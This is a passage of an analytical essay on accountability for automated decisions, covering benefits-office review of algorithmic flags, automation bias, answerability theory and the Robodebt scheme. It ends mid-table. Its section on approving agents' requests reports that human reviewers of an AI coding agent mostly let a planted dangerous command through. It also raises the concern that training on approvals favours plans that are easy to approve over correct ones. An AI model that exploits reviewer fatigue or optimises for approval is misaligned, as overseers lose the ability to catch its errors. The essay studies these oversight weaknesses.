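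People may also work differently during a test. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which eight Colorado unemployment-benefits adjudicators drafted follow-up questions for old claims, sometimes with an AI tool. Quality reviewers preferred the drafts written without the tool to the questions the agency had originally sent in 56 per cent of 105 comparisons, and preferred the originals in 26 per cent. The adjudicators may have been better than average, they had no backlog to clear, and they knew they were in a trial. A catch rate from an announced test with no backlog is therefore likely to be too high.

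Audits of flags don't cover the 9,500 claims that the program didn't flag. Some of those claimants may be over the income limit, and reviewing the flags more carefully wouldn't identify them.

### Causal share

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) measures how much of an outcome comes from the person and how much from the machine. It does this by calculating how uncertain the outcome remains for someone who knows the machine's output. The person contributes nothing if that output always determines the outcome, and everything if it gives no clue to the outcome.

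They measure uncertainty as *entropy*, in units called bits. When something happens with probability p and otherwise doesn't, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 0 for a certainty and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Let Z be the outcome (suspended or paid) and Y the program's output (flagged or not). The person's causal share is then

causal share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the program's output is known.

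For the benefits office, the calculation goes as follows:

- The office suspends 490 of 10,000 claims, so the total uncertainty is H(0.049), or about 0.282 bits.
- For the 9,500 claims without a flag, payment is certain, so the remaining uncertainty is 0.
- For the 500 flagged claims, the chance of a reversal is 2 per cent, which gives H(0.02), or about 0.141 bits. These are 5 per cent of all claims, so they add 0.05 × 0.141, or about 0.0071 bits, to the average.
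- The causal share is 0.0071 / 0.282, or about 2.5 per cent.

The full formula accounts for everything the automation does, including the data it gathers and how it analyses them, whereas this calculation uses only the flag. Knowing more about the automation can never increase the remaining uncertainty, so the caseworkers' true share may be below 2.5 per cent.

An odd feature of the measure becomes clear when the caseworkers behave differently. The table assumes that 100 of the 500 flags are wrong.

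| What the caseworkers do | Flags reversed | Wrong flags caught | Causal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign everything | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Reverse 10 flags, as they do now | 10 | At most 10 | 2.5% |
| Reverse every wrong flag and no others | 100 | 100 | 15% |
| Reverse 100 flags at random | 100 | About 20 | 15% |
| Toss a coin for each flag | About 250 | About 50 | 30% |

Caseworkers who decide by tossing coins get twice the causal share of caseworkers who review perfectly. This is because the model has no noise inside the system, so the person's share includes everything that the machine's output doesn't explain, even chance. A high share therefore doesn't show that the review changes the right things, although a low share does show that it changes little.

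The calculation also has to include claims that the program could have flagged but didn't. If the office used only the 500 flagged claims, the program's output would be the same for every claim and would explain none of the variation in outcomes. The caseworkers' share would then come out as 100 per cent, even though they approve nearly every flag.

Douer and Meyer used the model on an imaginary weapon that classifies objects as targets or not, with a human operator who makes the final decision. They assumed a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the weapon is. When the weapon was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share fell below 20 per cent. The operator could overrule the weapon every time, but had little influence because it was nearly always sensible to agree with it.

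### When agreeing is the right decision

That result also points to the main objection to using causal share as a test of responsibility. If the program's flags were all correct, the best possible caseworker would reverse none of them, and her causal share would be zero.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a case like this in an Israeli dairy. A sensor alerts the control-room operator when one of 30 milk tanks is empty, and the operator starts an automatic wash. About once a month a faulty sensor signals that a full tank is empty, and the wash ruins the milk. But 99.975 per cent of the alerts are true. Operators judge from memory whether a tank is full, and are right about 90 per cent of the time. Even when an operator thinks the tank still has milk, there is a 99.8 per cent chance it's empty. Climbing up to check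 costs 750 shekels in lost production, while washing a full tank costs 5,040. The best policy is therefore to start the wash after every alert, which makes the operator's causal share zero.

The researchers then asked five employees about an operator who had obeyed a false alert and lost 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator thought that this person bore little responsibility. The other four, including the shift supervisor and the chief financial officer, assigned far more. Five people in one factory can't show how common this disagreement is. The supervisor also pointed out that the operator could have called the colleague who had filled the tank half an hour earlier. The model left out this option and compared obeying the alert only with climbing the tank, which takes much more effort than a phone call.

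An operator who rightly trusted the sensor and one who pressed the button half asleep would both have a causal share of zero. Causal share measures whether a person made a difference, but moral responsibility depends partly on whether they should have made one. The benefits caseworkers sign at least 90 of the estimated 100 wrong flags. They had the authority to reverse every one, so their tiny causal share doesn't excuse them. A better excuse is that nobody can find most of these errors in 3 minutes, which shifts attention to whoever set their hours.

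An average is also unsuitable for judging a single decision. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), Douer and Meyer accept that one event gives no distribution from which to calculate entropy. They propose, among other measures, a score for how reasonable the person's action was given what the person knew at the time. It compares the expected value of the action with that of the best one available. A caseworker who signed a suspension with a hospital letter open in front of her would score badly, whatever her average share of responsibility. The score still depends on a moral judgement, because the assessor must assign values to wrongly stopping a payment and to wrongly continuing one.

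### How often people follow wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. The food-stamp experiment measured its effect on caseworkers. On the 35 questions for which the chatbot sometimes gave a wrong suggestion, caseworkers working alone were right 38 per cent of the time. A wrong suggestion lowered this by 18 percentage points. Accuracy fell most on the easy questions, by about two-thirds, although there were only four of these. Caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, close to zero.

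Yet the same caseworkers also rejected good advice. When every suggestion was right, they still answered only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly, compared with 22 per cent for those working alone. More scepticism would not have fixed this, because they couldn't tell which suggestions to doubt. The figures may not apply exactly to an office that suspends payments, since the caseworkers weren't allowed to look anything up and their real job is to help people apply for benefits, not to decide claims.

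*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at West Point, the American military academy, resisted wrong AI advice better than the general public. Members of the public changed their initial identification to match a wrong AI recommendation in 9.0 per cent of cases, compared with 3.9 per cent among cadets. But the cadets were no better at accepting correct advice that they had initially disagreed with. The comparison can't isolate the effect of training, since cadets differ from the public in many other ways.

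A convincing test of automation bias has to establish what the person would have decided alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes a method of counting cases in which someone abandons a correct judgement for the system's wrong one. The benefits office could do the same by giving caseworkers a mixture of flagged and unflagged files, asking for a decision, and only then showing them the program's result. The study also describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed, so giving caseworkers more than 3 minutes might not reduce the bias by itself.

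The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. An office makes wrong flags more likely to go uncorrected if a caseworker can approve a flag with one click but needs to write a paragraph to reverse it.

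### Approving an agent's requests

Agents make review harder because they ask for approval repeatedly. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to work with its coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

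The company published these figures to justify replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and people might be more careful with their own files. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent is a difference between groups of testers, and those who got through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. Even so, nearly nine in ten testers let the command through, though it was meant to be obvious.

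Dissanayake and colleagues studied errors that were much harder to spot, and their participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39 per cent). When participants missed a defect, they were usually sure that nothing was wrong, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses. Self-described advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent and beginners 17 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The sample was small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

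The misplaced confidence may arise because people accept a convenient sign of success instead of checking whether the work succeeded. Dhanorkar reports that developers who find an agent's code hard to review treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. In the experiment, participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) notes that when an agent is working through a long task on a computer, most errors go undetected as they happen.

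### Losing the skill to review

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able the operator is to step in when it fails. An agent's user has to pursue her own task, follow a long stream of actions and judge each request as an expert would. They argue that current products are built around what the agent needs to display and give her little help in keeping up.

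The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker than that for automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on reduced vigilance and critical thinking, reports from users struggling to stay engaged, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people using a language model to write essays. Brain activity during assisted work doesn't show how well those people would later write without help. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said her coding skills were "getting rusty", but this is only her impression. A direct test would have caseworkers who use the program decide a set of files without it every few months, and would compare their accuracy over time with that of colleagues who had never used it.

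The vendor would create a further danger by retraining the program on the caseworkers' decisions. The 490 signed suspensions would be treated as examples of correct flags, though at least 90 of them would probably be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues warn of the same feedback loop in AI agents. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, training can favour plans that are easy to approve over plans that are right. They don't measure how often this happens.

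### Whether review can work

One objection to Mitchell and colleagues is that people will learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. Some findings favour the more hopeful view. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites work by Shao and colleagues in which people and agents got better results by collaborating. Users of Anthropic's coding agent also rejected many of its plans, so they were still making choices.

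The programming experiment offers the best evidence that reviewers can improve. Participants fixed 28 per cent of hidden defects in the first round of three tasks. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 51 per cent in the second round. Practice may explain part of this improvement, since there was no comparison group without feedback.

But the same experiment suggests that alertness can fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after one in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the 11 tasks came from only six people. If the pattern holds, a single success was enough to make people relax, and most agents succeed many times between failures. This supports Mitchell and colleagues' complaint about design more than their claim that overseers inevitably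 get worse. People can review well when something directs their attention to the right place. Current systems seldom do that, though better approval screens might.

The benefits office could do some of this with its existing 25 hours. If the caseworkers fully read 75 randomly chosen files, they would see about 15 of the 100 wrong flags. If the audit showed that 60 of the wrong flags were among 120 claims with late wage reports, the caseworkers could read 75 of those claims instead and see about 37 wrong flags in the same time. They would still sign the other 425 files without reading them in full.

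## Testing whether someone can answer for a decision

An auditor can use measures of review, such as the override rate, to learn how much difference the caseworkers make, but these measures don't help a claimant whose payments have stopped. She wants somebody to tell her why they stopped, listen to her reply, and restore the money if the reason was a bad one. An office can fail to do this even if its program tracks every relevant reason and its manager understands the program perfectly.

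### What philosophers mean by answering

Philosophers broadly agree that answering for something means giving one's reasons for it rather than describing its causes. They disagree about how much of moral responsibility consists in this.

Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, a person is morally responsible for something if she is open, in principle, to demands to justify it. Such demands make sense only for things that reflect her judgement about reasons. People can sensibly ask a man to justify his beliefs, his fears and many of the things he failed to notice, because these generally reflect what he takes to matter, even if he never thought his reasons through or can't remember them. Asking him why he is short, however, can at most be a request for causes. By this standard, a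 caseworker who signs a file without opening it is usually answerable for not opening it, even if she never consciously decided to skip it.

Smith says "in principle" because there may be nobody in a position to make the demand. Duff, in *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?* (2005), includes the person asking in the definition, so that to be responsible is to be responsible *to* someone *for* something, within a shared practice. A university teacher must answer to her students and colleagues for her teaching, but not for her religious opinions unless they affect her work. So to find out what someone must answer for, we need to know how she is related to the people asking.

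David Shoemaker thinks answerability is only one of three kinds of responsibility. He set out this view in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) and developed it in *Responsibility from the Margins*, which Talbert (2016) reviews. *Attributability* concerns a person's character, *answerability* the quality of her judgement, and *accountability* the regard she shows for others. An answerable person must be able to say why she did one thing instead of another, so she must also be able to see the reasons for the alternative. Shoemaker thinks psychopaths largely lack this ability where other people's interests are concerned. On his view, we can despise a psychopath for cruelty, but it makes little sense to criticise the judgement behind it. Smith, in a paper with the same main title as Shoemaker's, replies that attributability is not a form of responsibility at all, and that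 accountability is just answerability where someone has broken an obligation to others.

An assessor can use Shoemaker's contrastive question without settling how many kinds of responsibility there are. The question is useful because it is hard to dodge. If a claimant asks why the office stopped her payments, a clerk can reply that she missed an appointment. But that reply doesn't answer her if she asks why the office stopped them instead of telephoning her first.

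### Who is entitled to ask

In *Relations of Responsibility*, Gardner argued against Duff that basic responsibility is the ability to give an account of oneself to anyone, whether or not they have a right to it. Duff's responsibility and Bovens's accountability are both relationships with a particular forum. The two views need different tests, because the manager whose contract forbids her to discuss cases fully has the ability Gardner describes, but no claimant can make her use it.

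The forum needs abilities too. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes a forum as "able to question and evaluate conduct". A parliamentary committee that receives a two-page summary and has no power to call witnesses does not meet that description.

Baum and colleagues describe the right to ask as what the jurist Wesley Hohfeld called a *power*, the ability to change what someone else is obliged to do. When a claimant with standing asks about a decision, someone in the office becomes obliged to explain it to her. A curious stranger who asks the same question creates no such obligation. Standing also doesn't depend on whether a good answer exists. In their example of the professor's secretary agent, a student who has gone without supervision is entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent weighed his requests. So an office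 cannot tell a claimant that she has no right to ask because the program is too complicated to explain.

In *Responsibility and Reciprocity* (2018), Duff argues that anyone who calls others to account must treat them with respect, take what they say seriously and be ready to answer to them in turn. A benefits office constantly asks claimants to account for their earnings and absences, and on Duff's view it weakens its right to do so if it will not answer their questions.

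### The possible replies

Baum and colleagues list several replies a person can give to a legitimate demand. Some replies concede more than others, for example when the person is answering a claimant who has gone without her money.

| Reply | What it concedes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The office stopped the payment, but was right to | "Your income was over the limit in March, and this is your employer's report" |
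| Excuse | The office was wrong to stop it, but does not deserve blame | "Your employer gave us another person's wages under your number, and we could not have known" |
| Exemption | The harm occurred, but the office had no duty to guard against it | "You are short of money because your landlord raised the rent" |
| Denial | Nothing, since the office did not cause the harm | "We paid you on Monday, and your bank returned the money" |
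| Apology | The office was wrong and has no excuse | "We had the hospital's letter and did not read it" |

A denial is an answer in a weaker sense than the others. Duff separates answering a charge from answering for an act. A man accused of burglary who proves he was elsewhere has answered the charge but has nothing to answer for. Someone who offers a justification or an excuse accepts that the act was his.

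Official letters often don't make clear which of these replies the office is giving. If an office writes that it followed the correct procedure and regrets any inconvenience, the claimant cannot tell whether the office thinks it was right. An assessor should be able to say which reply the office gave, because each needs different evidence. A justification needs proof of the claimant's income, while an excuse needs proof of what the staff could have known.

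### Owing an answer without being at fault

A claimant sometimes loses money she was entitled to even though everyone in the office was careful. The main dispute in this part of the literature is whether anyone then owes her an answer.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the driver is answerable to the child's family. On this account, two facts together are enough to make a person answerable for a harm:

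- The person caused it.
- The person already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

Kiener calls this *strict* moral answerability because neither clause requires fault. Everyone who drives has to guard against accidents, and this driver caused one. To answer for it, he may only need to say that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control, and to assure the family that he takes the child's death seriously.

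Strict answerability is much less severe than *strict liability*, under which a careful person can still be punished or have to pay compensation. Under strict answerability, the driver avoids blame by showing that he took care. *Legal and moral responsibility* draws the same distinction in criminal law, and finds that strict liability seems to conflict with the principle that criminal responsibility should follow moral responsibility, while strict answerability does not.

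Kiener's argument builds on Gardner's point that a reason we fail to act on becomes a reason to do the next best thing. If a parent has a reason to take the children to the beach today and fails to, the parent then has a reason to go tomorrow or at least apologise. The driver took every precaution, but the child's death is what the precautions were meant to prevent. Giving the family an account is part of the next best thing he can do. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would add an insult to their loss.

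Kiener admits that this argument is not conclusive. The driver might owe the family only the sympathy that anyone close to a tragedy should show. But the family can also ask him how fast he was driving and when he last had the brakes checked. They could not ask a bystander such questions, even though a bystander owes them sympathy too, which suggests that the driver owes them something more specific.

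Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable. To be answerable for a harm, a person must have had access to the reasons against what he did, which requires an opportunity to respond to them in the situation. A driver who could not have seen the child had no such opportunity. He also has no bad policy to correct in hindsight.

Kiener, who developed the theory in *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), accepts that answerability requires an opportunity, but distinguishes the chance to respond at the moment of acting, which the driver lacked, from the earlier chance to take precautions. When the driver checks his brakes, he is already responding to the reason not to run people over. Baum and colleagues apply this reply to AI agents. The professor cannot watch every message her agent sends, but she has another chance to guard against a leaked manuscript each time she revises its instructions or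 inspects its work.

The reply succeeds against Shoemaker's argument about opportunity. Shoemaker could still say that the driver used his earlier opportunity well, and so has to answer for his precautions but not for the death. In practice the two positions differ little, since the family would begin by asking about the precautions.

Like tracing, the reply is also limited to types of harm that someone could have foreseen, because nobody can take precautions against the others. This limit hardly matters for a benefits office, since wrongly stopping a payment is the most obvious harm it could do. So the office cannot refuse to answer a claimant on the grounds that an internal inquiry found no one at fault.

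### Whether answerability is a separate condition

Answerability can mean that a person morally owes an answer, or that there is an arrangement through which somebody can get it from her. These two meanings allow it to be both a form of responsibility, as Smith, Duff and Kiener all think, and a condition of it. Smith's definition requires only that the person owes an answer. An official in a country without courts or a free press can owe the public an answer that nobody will ever obtain. The assessor tests the arrangement, which tracing does not guarantee.

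Someone can still be responsible for a decision when there is no forum to answer to. An official who hides a fault from every forum may deserve more blame for hiding it. Control over a machine doesn't always require answerability either, since a dictator who answers to no one may control a weapon precisely. The case for adding answerability as a third condition is practical. Without a forum, other people cannot hold anyone responsible, even someone who deserves it. The people in charge also lose information. A claimant knows that she was in hospital, but if she can't challenge the suspension, the manager may not find out and may keep running a faulty program in good faith. Answerability therefore helps people keep control that they would otherwise lose without noticing.

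### Whether the program has to be explainable

For many AI systems, nobody can say in detail why they produced a particular output. Researchers disagree about whether this prevents people from answering for decisions that rely on these systems.

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) imagine a manager called Herbert who chooses among job applicants. His company's software ranks April, a Black woman, last. If her race influenced the ranking, somebody should be responsible for the discrimination, but the developers may have had no way to foresee it. Baum, Mantel and colleagues therefore argue that such decisions often need a human who makes the final choice in each case. That person must also know what he is doing. If Herbert sees only the ranking, he may be responsible for rejecting April without being responsible for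 discriminating against her.

"Answerable Control" concludes that the software should give Herbert reasons he can weigh against his own. He needs these reasons most when he disagrees with the software. It may have one relevant fact and Herbert another, and the right choice may be clear only to someone who has both. If the software gives him only a ranking, he can't combine the two facts.

Baum, Mantel and colleagues use "responsibility" to mean being a fitting target of praise or blame, and they explicitly distinguish this from answerability. So their argument shows only what Herbert would need to know before he could deserve blame for discriminating. Kiener's account and the later work by Baum and colleagues imply that he owes April an answer whether or not the software is explainable. Without an explanation, though, he may be able to tell her only that the software ranked her last.

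Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think that demanding explanations is a mistake. They criticise popular tools that explain an opaque model after the fact, and call the resulting explanations rationalisations. One of these tools, LIME, takes a single decision, such as a bank's refusal to lend to an applicant, and builds a simple formula that gives the same result for him. The bank can then use the formula to tell him that he would have got the loan with a somewhat higher income. But another applicant would get a different formula. Just as a straight line can touch a curve at one point without following it elsewhere, a simple formula can match a complicated model for one person without describing how the model works.

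They argue that explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Doctors have used paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain, because trials showed it was safe and effective. Conversely, a simple, transparent formula might allocate donated organs fairly except that it reduces the chances of patients who drive red sports cars. Nobody should trust that formula, even though everyone could understand it. In their view, trust should depend on whether the people using a reliable system can justify the benefits and harms that result. Justifying a decision requires normative reasons for it, not the motives behind it. They compare this to the work of an American appeal judge, who checks whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound without trying to discover that judge's true motives.

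Babic and colleagues are right that a claimant gains little from a diagram of the program. But their position works better for defending a policy than for answering a person. A hospital can justify its system for allocating organs by showing that it saves more lives than the alternatives, but a patient can't learn from this whether the system used his correct blood group. The comparison with appeals also counts partly against them. The trial judge has to give reasons, the losing side may challenge them, and the appeal judge can reverse the result. An opaque system has no such safeguards unless people build them around it.

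Whether someone can answer for a decision without knowing the program's reasons depends largely on whether there is a standard outside the program. The benefit rules say who qualifies, so an officer can justify a suspension by showing that the claimant's income was over the limit, even if she does not know how the program selected the claim. She would need to know more if the claimant asked why the program checks people in her street so often. No such rule determines who is the best applicant for the job Herbert is filling, so he needs either the software's reasons or enough time to read April's application and form his own.

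### Putting one decision to the test

The answer test starts from a decision that has already affected someone. The assessor writes down four things before contacting the office:

1. Who is asking, and what entitles them to a reply.
2. What they may ask.
3. What would count as an answer.
4. What must change if the answer fails, and who will change it.

One example is the claimant who lost her payments because she was in hospital on the day of her yearly appointment. It is her money, so she is entitled to ask why she lost it, and she may appeal to the tribunal. The assessor should get her permission and then follow her question through the channel that claimants normally use, because an enquiry from an auditor would go straight to the best-informed person.

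She might ask what the office believes she did (the facts), why that justifies stopping her money (the rule), or why the office relies on a program that cannot detect that she was in hospital (the system). Staff will often answer the first question and refuse the third. Their refusal may be acceptable if the tribunal or parliament can ask the third question for her. The assessor should record any question that no forum may ask.

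To count as an answer, a reply must give the reason the office acted on at the time and address her objection. A matched pair, like those used for tracking, provides a quick check. If the office would send the same letter to someone who simply forgot the appointment, the letter hasn't answered her. For example, "You did not attend on 4 March" doesn't answer her, because it is true of both people.

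For the fourth item, the assessor might write that the manager must restore the payment within five working days and look for other hospital patients among the people suspended for missing appointments. Paying only the patient who complained would leave the others in hospital without money.

When the claimant telephones, she reaches no one who can both explain the decision correctly and restore her payment. A clerk reads out the date of the missed appointment. She asks for someone who can explain, and the appeals officer correctly tells her that the program does not take hospital stays into account, but the officer cannot restore the payment. The manager can restore it, but she still believes that the program makes an exception for people in hospital, and she defends the office by telling the claimant so.

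The office can still pass the test after the manager gives a wrong answer, if the claimant's question leads her to read the hospital's letter, withdraw what she said, restore the payment and look for similar cases. The office fails if she repeats that the program spares patients.

Baum and colleagues developed their account for an individual in charge of an agent, and say it needs further work before it covers institutions. Someone assessing an office therefore also has to record the name of a person who speaks for the office and must stand by what she tells claimants. Examining one decision can show that there is a question nobody is allowed to ask, or that nobody who hears about a particular fault has the authority to correct it, but it cannot show how often the office answers well.

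### Replies that fail the test

A reply can be completely accurate without showing that anyone answers for the decision. The office might send the claimant an entry from the program's log, with the time of the flag, the number of the rule and the change in her status. Kiener distinguishes the role of an answerable person from that of an eyewitness, who gives a detached report of events, and a log entry is at best an eyewitness report. To find out whether anyone answers for the decision, the claimant can ask why the rule was a good reason to stop her money in these circumstances.

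A more dangerous reply gives a reason that somebody came up with after the decision. Suppose the program stopped the claimant's payments because she missed the appointment. A clerk receives her complaint, searches her file, finds that her income went over the limit in May, and writes that this is why her payments stopped. If the figure is correct, the office may have been entitled to stop them, so on Babic and colleagues' view it has a normative reason and perhaps needs nothing more. But the new reason hides the fault, and the next hospital patient who misses an appointment will lose her money too. The office can guard against this by recording its reason when it makes each decision, so that an assessor can compare the record with the later reply.

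Referring the claimant to the supplier is sometimes partly right. According to Baum and colleagues, the provider of an AI agent must answer if the agent cannot take up reasonable instructions or does not follow them. Likewise, perhaps only the supplier of the benefits program can explain why the program ignored a correct setting. But the supplier cannot explain why the office bought the program or why it kept using it after the first complaints. These two questions go unanswered if the office refers everything to the supplier.

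Some offices answer well for their decisions but change nothing. An appeals officer might write to hospital patients every month to explain the fault clearly and apologise, while the program suspends more of them. Each letter is honest, and after a few months the office can no longer claim it didn't know about the fault.

The last failure, in which nobody asks questions, is the hardest to notice because it produces no bad replies. If the law excludes screening decisions from appeal, the office may receive no questions. The same can happen where people have a right to ask but don't know that a program was involved. Before treating a lack of complaints as evidence of good answers, an assessor should check whether claimants knew what they could complain about and to whom.

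### Robodebt

Most of these failures occurred together in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019. In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

The Department of Human Services compared the income people declared while claiming benefits with the income employers reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but employers' reports often covered a whole year. When the figures disagreed and the person did not supply other evidence, the scheme spread the employer's total evenly over the period of the job.

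Suppose a student earned 26,000 dollars between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits until June, correctly declaring that she earned nothing while on them. If her employer had reported the job as lasting all year, Robodebt averaged her earnings across the year's 26 fortnights. It then treated her as having earned 1,000 dollars in each fortnight she was on benefits, and calculated a debt. The invented benefits office made the same mistake with the fruit picker, except that Robodebt demanded back money people had already received.

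In practice, Robodebt made people prove that they did not owe a debt, although the law required the government to establish that they did. Compliance officers could previously obtain payslips from employers themselves. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find them, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. Officials demanded explanations from people who had declared their income honestly, but could not adequately explain the scheme's method to them.

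In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that averaging income in this way was not consistent with the legislation. Early in 2015, officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the proposal would need a change in the law. That warning was gone by the time the proposal reached the cabinet. The commission found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled by not asking why the warning no longer applied, a finding he rejected.

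Hill uses the term *qualification attrition* for the loss of caveats as a proposal moves towards approval. In Hill's main example, everyone is competent and nobody makes an obvious error. The commission was more critical of the people involved in Robodebt, but the effect was similar, since ministers approved the scheme without seeing the strongest reason against it.

Several forums could ask about the debts, and for four years none of them obtained an answer that stopped the scheme.

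| Who asked | What they could ask | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Why do I owe this money? | Staff could repeat the figure and ask for payslips |
| Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Is this person's debt valid? | From 2017, members rejected debts based on averaging, but the department kept the method |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman | Is the scheme fair and lawful? | Officials misled the 2017 investigation |
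| Federal Court | Can averaging alone prove a debt? | The government conceded in November 2019 that it could not |

A forum can ask the right question and still fail to correct the system, as the tribunal did. The department did not challenge the rulings in a higher forum, where a decision would have been public. Because the tribunal did not publish its decisions at this level, other recipients could not learn from them. Each successful appeal corrected one person's debt but did not change the method.

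Some of the people who dealt with recipients had the opposite problem. They understood what was wrong but could not stop it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors that the scheme was raising debts that people did not owe. The lawyers who had advised against averaging could have given recipients the most useful answer, but recipients had no way to ask them. In 2018 an outside law firm also concluded in a draft opinion that the method was unlawful, but the Department of Social Services never had the draft finalised.

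The court cases finally changed this. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in early 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which left the court with little to decide. The government conceded a second case, brought by Deanna Amato. In 2021, the judge who approved a class action settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

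Robodebt supports Babic and colleagues' view that explanation is not enough. Dividing a year's income by 26 is simple arithmetic, and many recipients worked out for themselves what the department had done, so the computer did not have to be explainable for people to see the problem. Officials could explain the calculation but could not justify it, and they concealed the legal advice from the people who might have forced them to try.

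### Answering for code that an AI wrote

LLVM, an open-source project that makes tools for building compilers, adopted a policy in early 2026 that is a small example of answerability before any harm occurs. Contributors may use AI to write code, but they must read and review it before asking anyone else to look at it, and they should be able to answer questions about it during the review. Under the policy, the contributor is considered the author regardless of which tools they used.

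All four parts of the answer test are easy to identify here. A reviewer asks about the proposed change, the contributor has to explain it, and the reviewers can leave it out if the explanation is poor. The contributor can give reasons for the code that reviewers can check against the code itself, so nobody needs to know how the AI model arrived at it.

A contributor could cheat by pasting the reviewer's questions into the same AI model and submitting its replies. Reviewers can make this harder by asking why the contributor chose one approach over another and following up on the answer, but they cannot rule it out. The policy works partly because the reviewers are experts who can reject code before anyone uses it. A benefits claimant usually learns of a decision after her payments have stopped, and she can't reject the program that made it.

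## When people approve the parts and nobody can explain the whole

The claimant who lost her payments while she was in hospital could take her question to each of the four people who signed the suspension. Each can defend their own part, from matching the records to releasing the suspension, and all four may be right. But the file has no hospital letter in it, and none of the four signed to confirm that the file was complete, so giving them more time to read it would not have helped her.

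### Many hands

This is a small case of the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued that particular people should answer for what they themselves caused and chose. He rejected the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone together, because he thought both distort the idea of responsibility.

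Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, explains that under this standard a person is responsible for an outcome if something she did or failed to do helped to cause it, and if she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The four people who signed all helped to cause the suspension, because the payments would have continued if any one of them had refused. Their best excuse is ignorance, which Thompson accepts only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. As with tracing, the excuse fails if the person should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. A supervisor who has signed these suspensions for years should know that some people miss appointments because they are ill. A clerk who only compares names and reference numbers has a better excuse.

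Thompson admits that after an investigator has given every person their fair share of the blame, the total is often smaller than the harm, and may be much smaller.

The term "many hands" covers two different situations. Braham and van Hees call it a *responsibility void* when several people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. Responsibility is *fragmented* when at least some of them are responsible, but for different features of the outcome. If the supervisor should have asked about illness and the manager should have tested the program, responsibility for the hospital patient's suspension is fragmented. If neither could have known, there may be a void. A claimant can't tell which has happened to her, because in both cases everyone she asks says the rest was somebody else's job.

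Software increases the number of people whose decisions affect an outcome. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients. Its software contained timing errors. The manufacturer had removed the hardware interlocks that protected patients on earlier models, and hospital operators saw so many cryptic error messages that they got used to continuing past them. One of the same software errors existed in the earlier Therac-20, where it injured nobody because the interlocks were still in place. So the programmer's mistake, the engineers' decision and the operators' habit were much more dangerous together than apart, and no one had the job of considering them together.

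### Three officials and three votes

The whole can be wrong even when everyone judges their own part correctly. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit's work on how groups form judgements explains why.

Suppose a panel of three officials, Adams, Brook and Cole, has to decide whether to suspend a claim. The rules require suspension if the wages on file belong to the claimant, she earned them this month, and they are over the limit. Adams thinks the wages belong to someone with a similar name. Brook thinks she earned them last month. Cole thinks part of the sum was travel expenses, so she is under the limit. Each official accepts that the other two conditions are met.

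| | The wages are hers | She earned them this month | They are over the limit | Suspend? |
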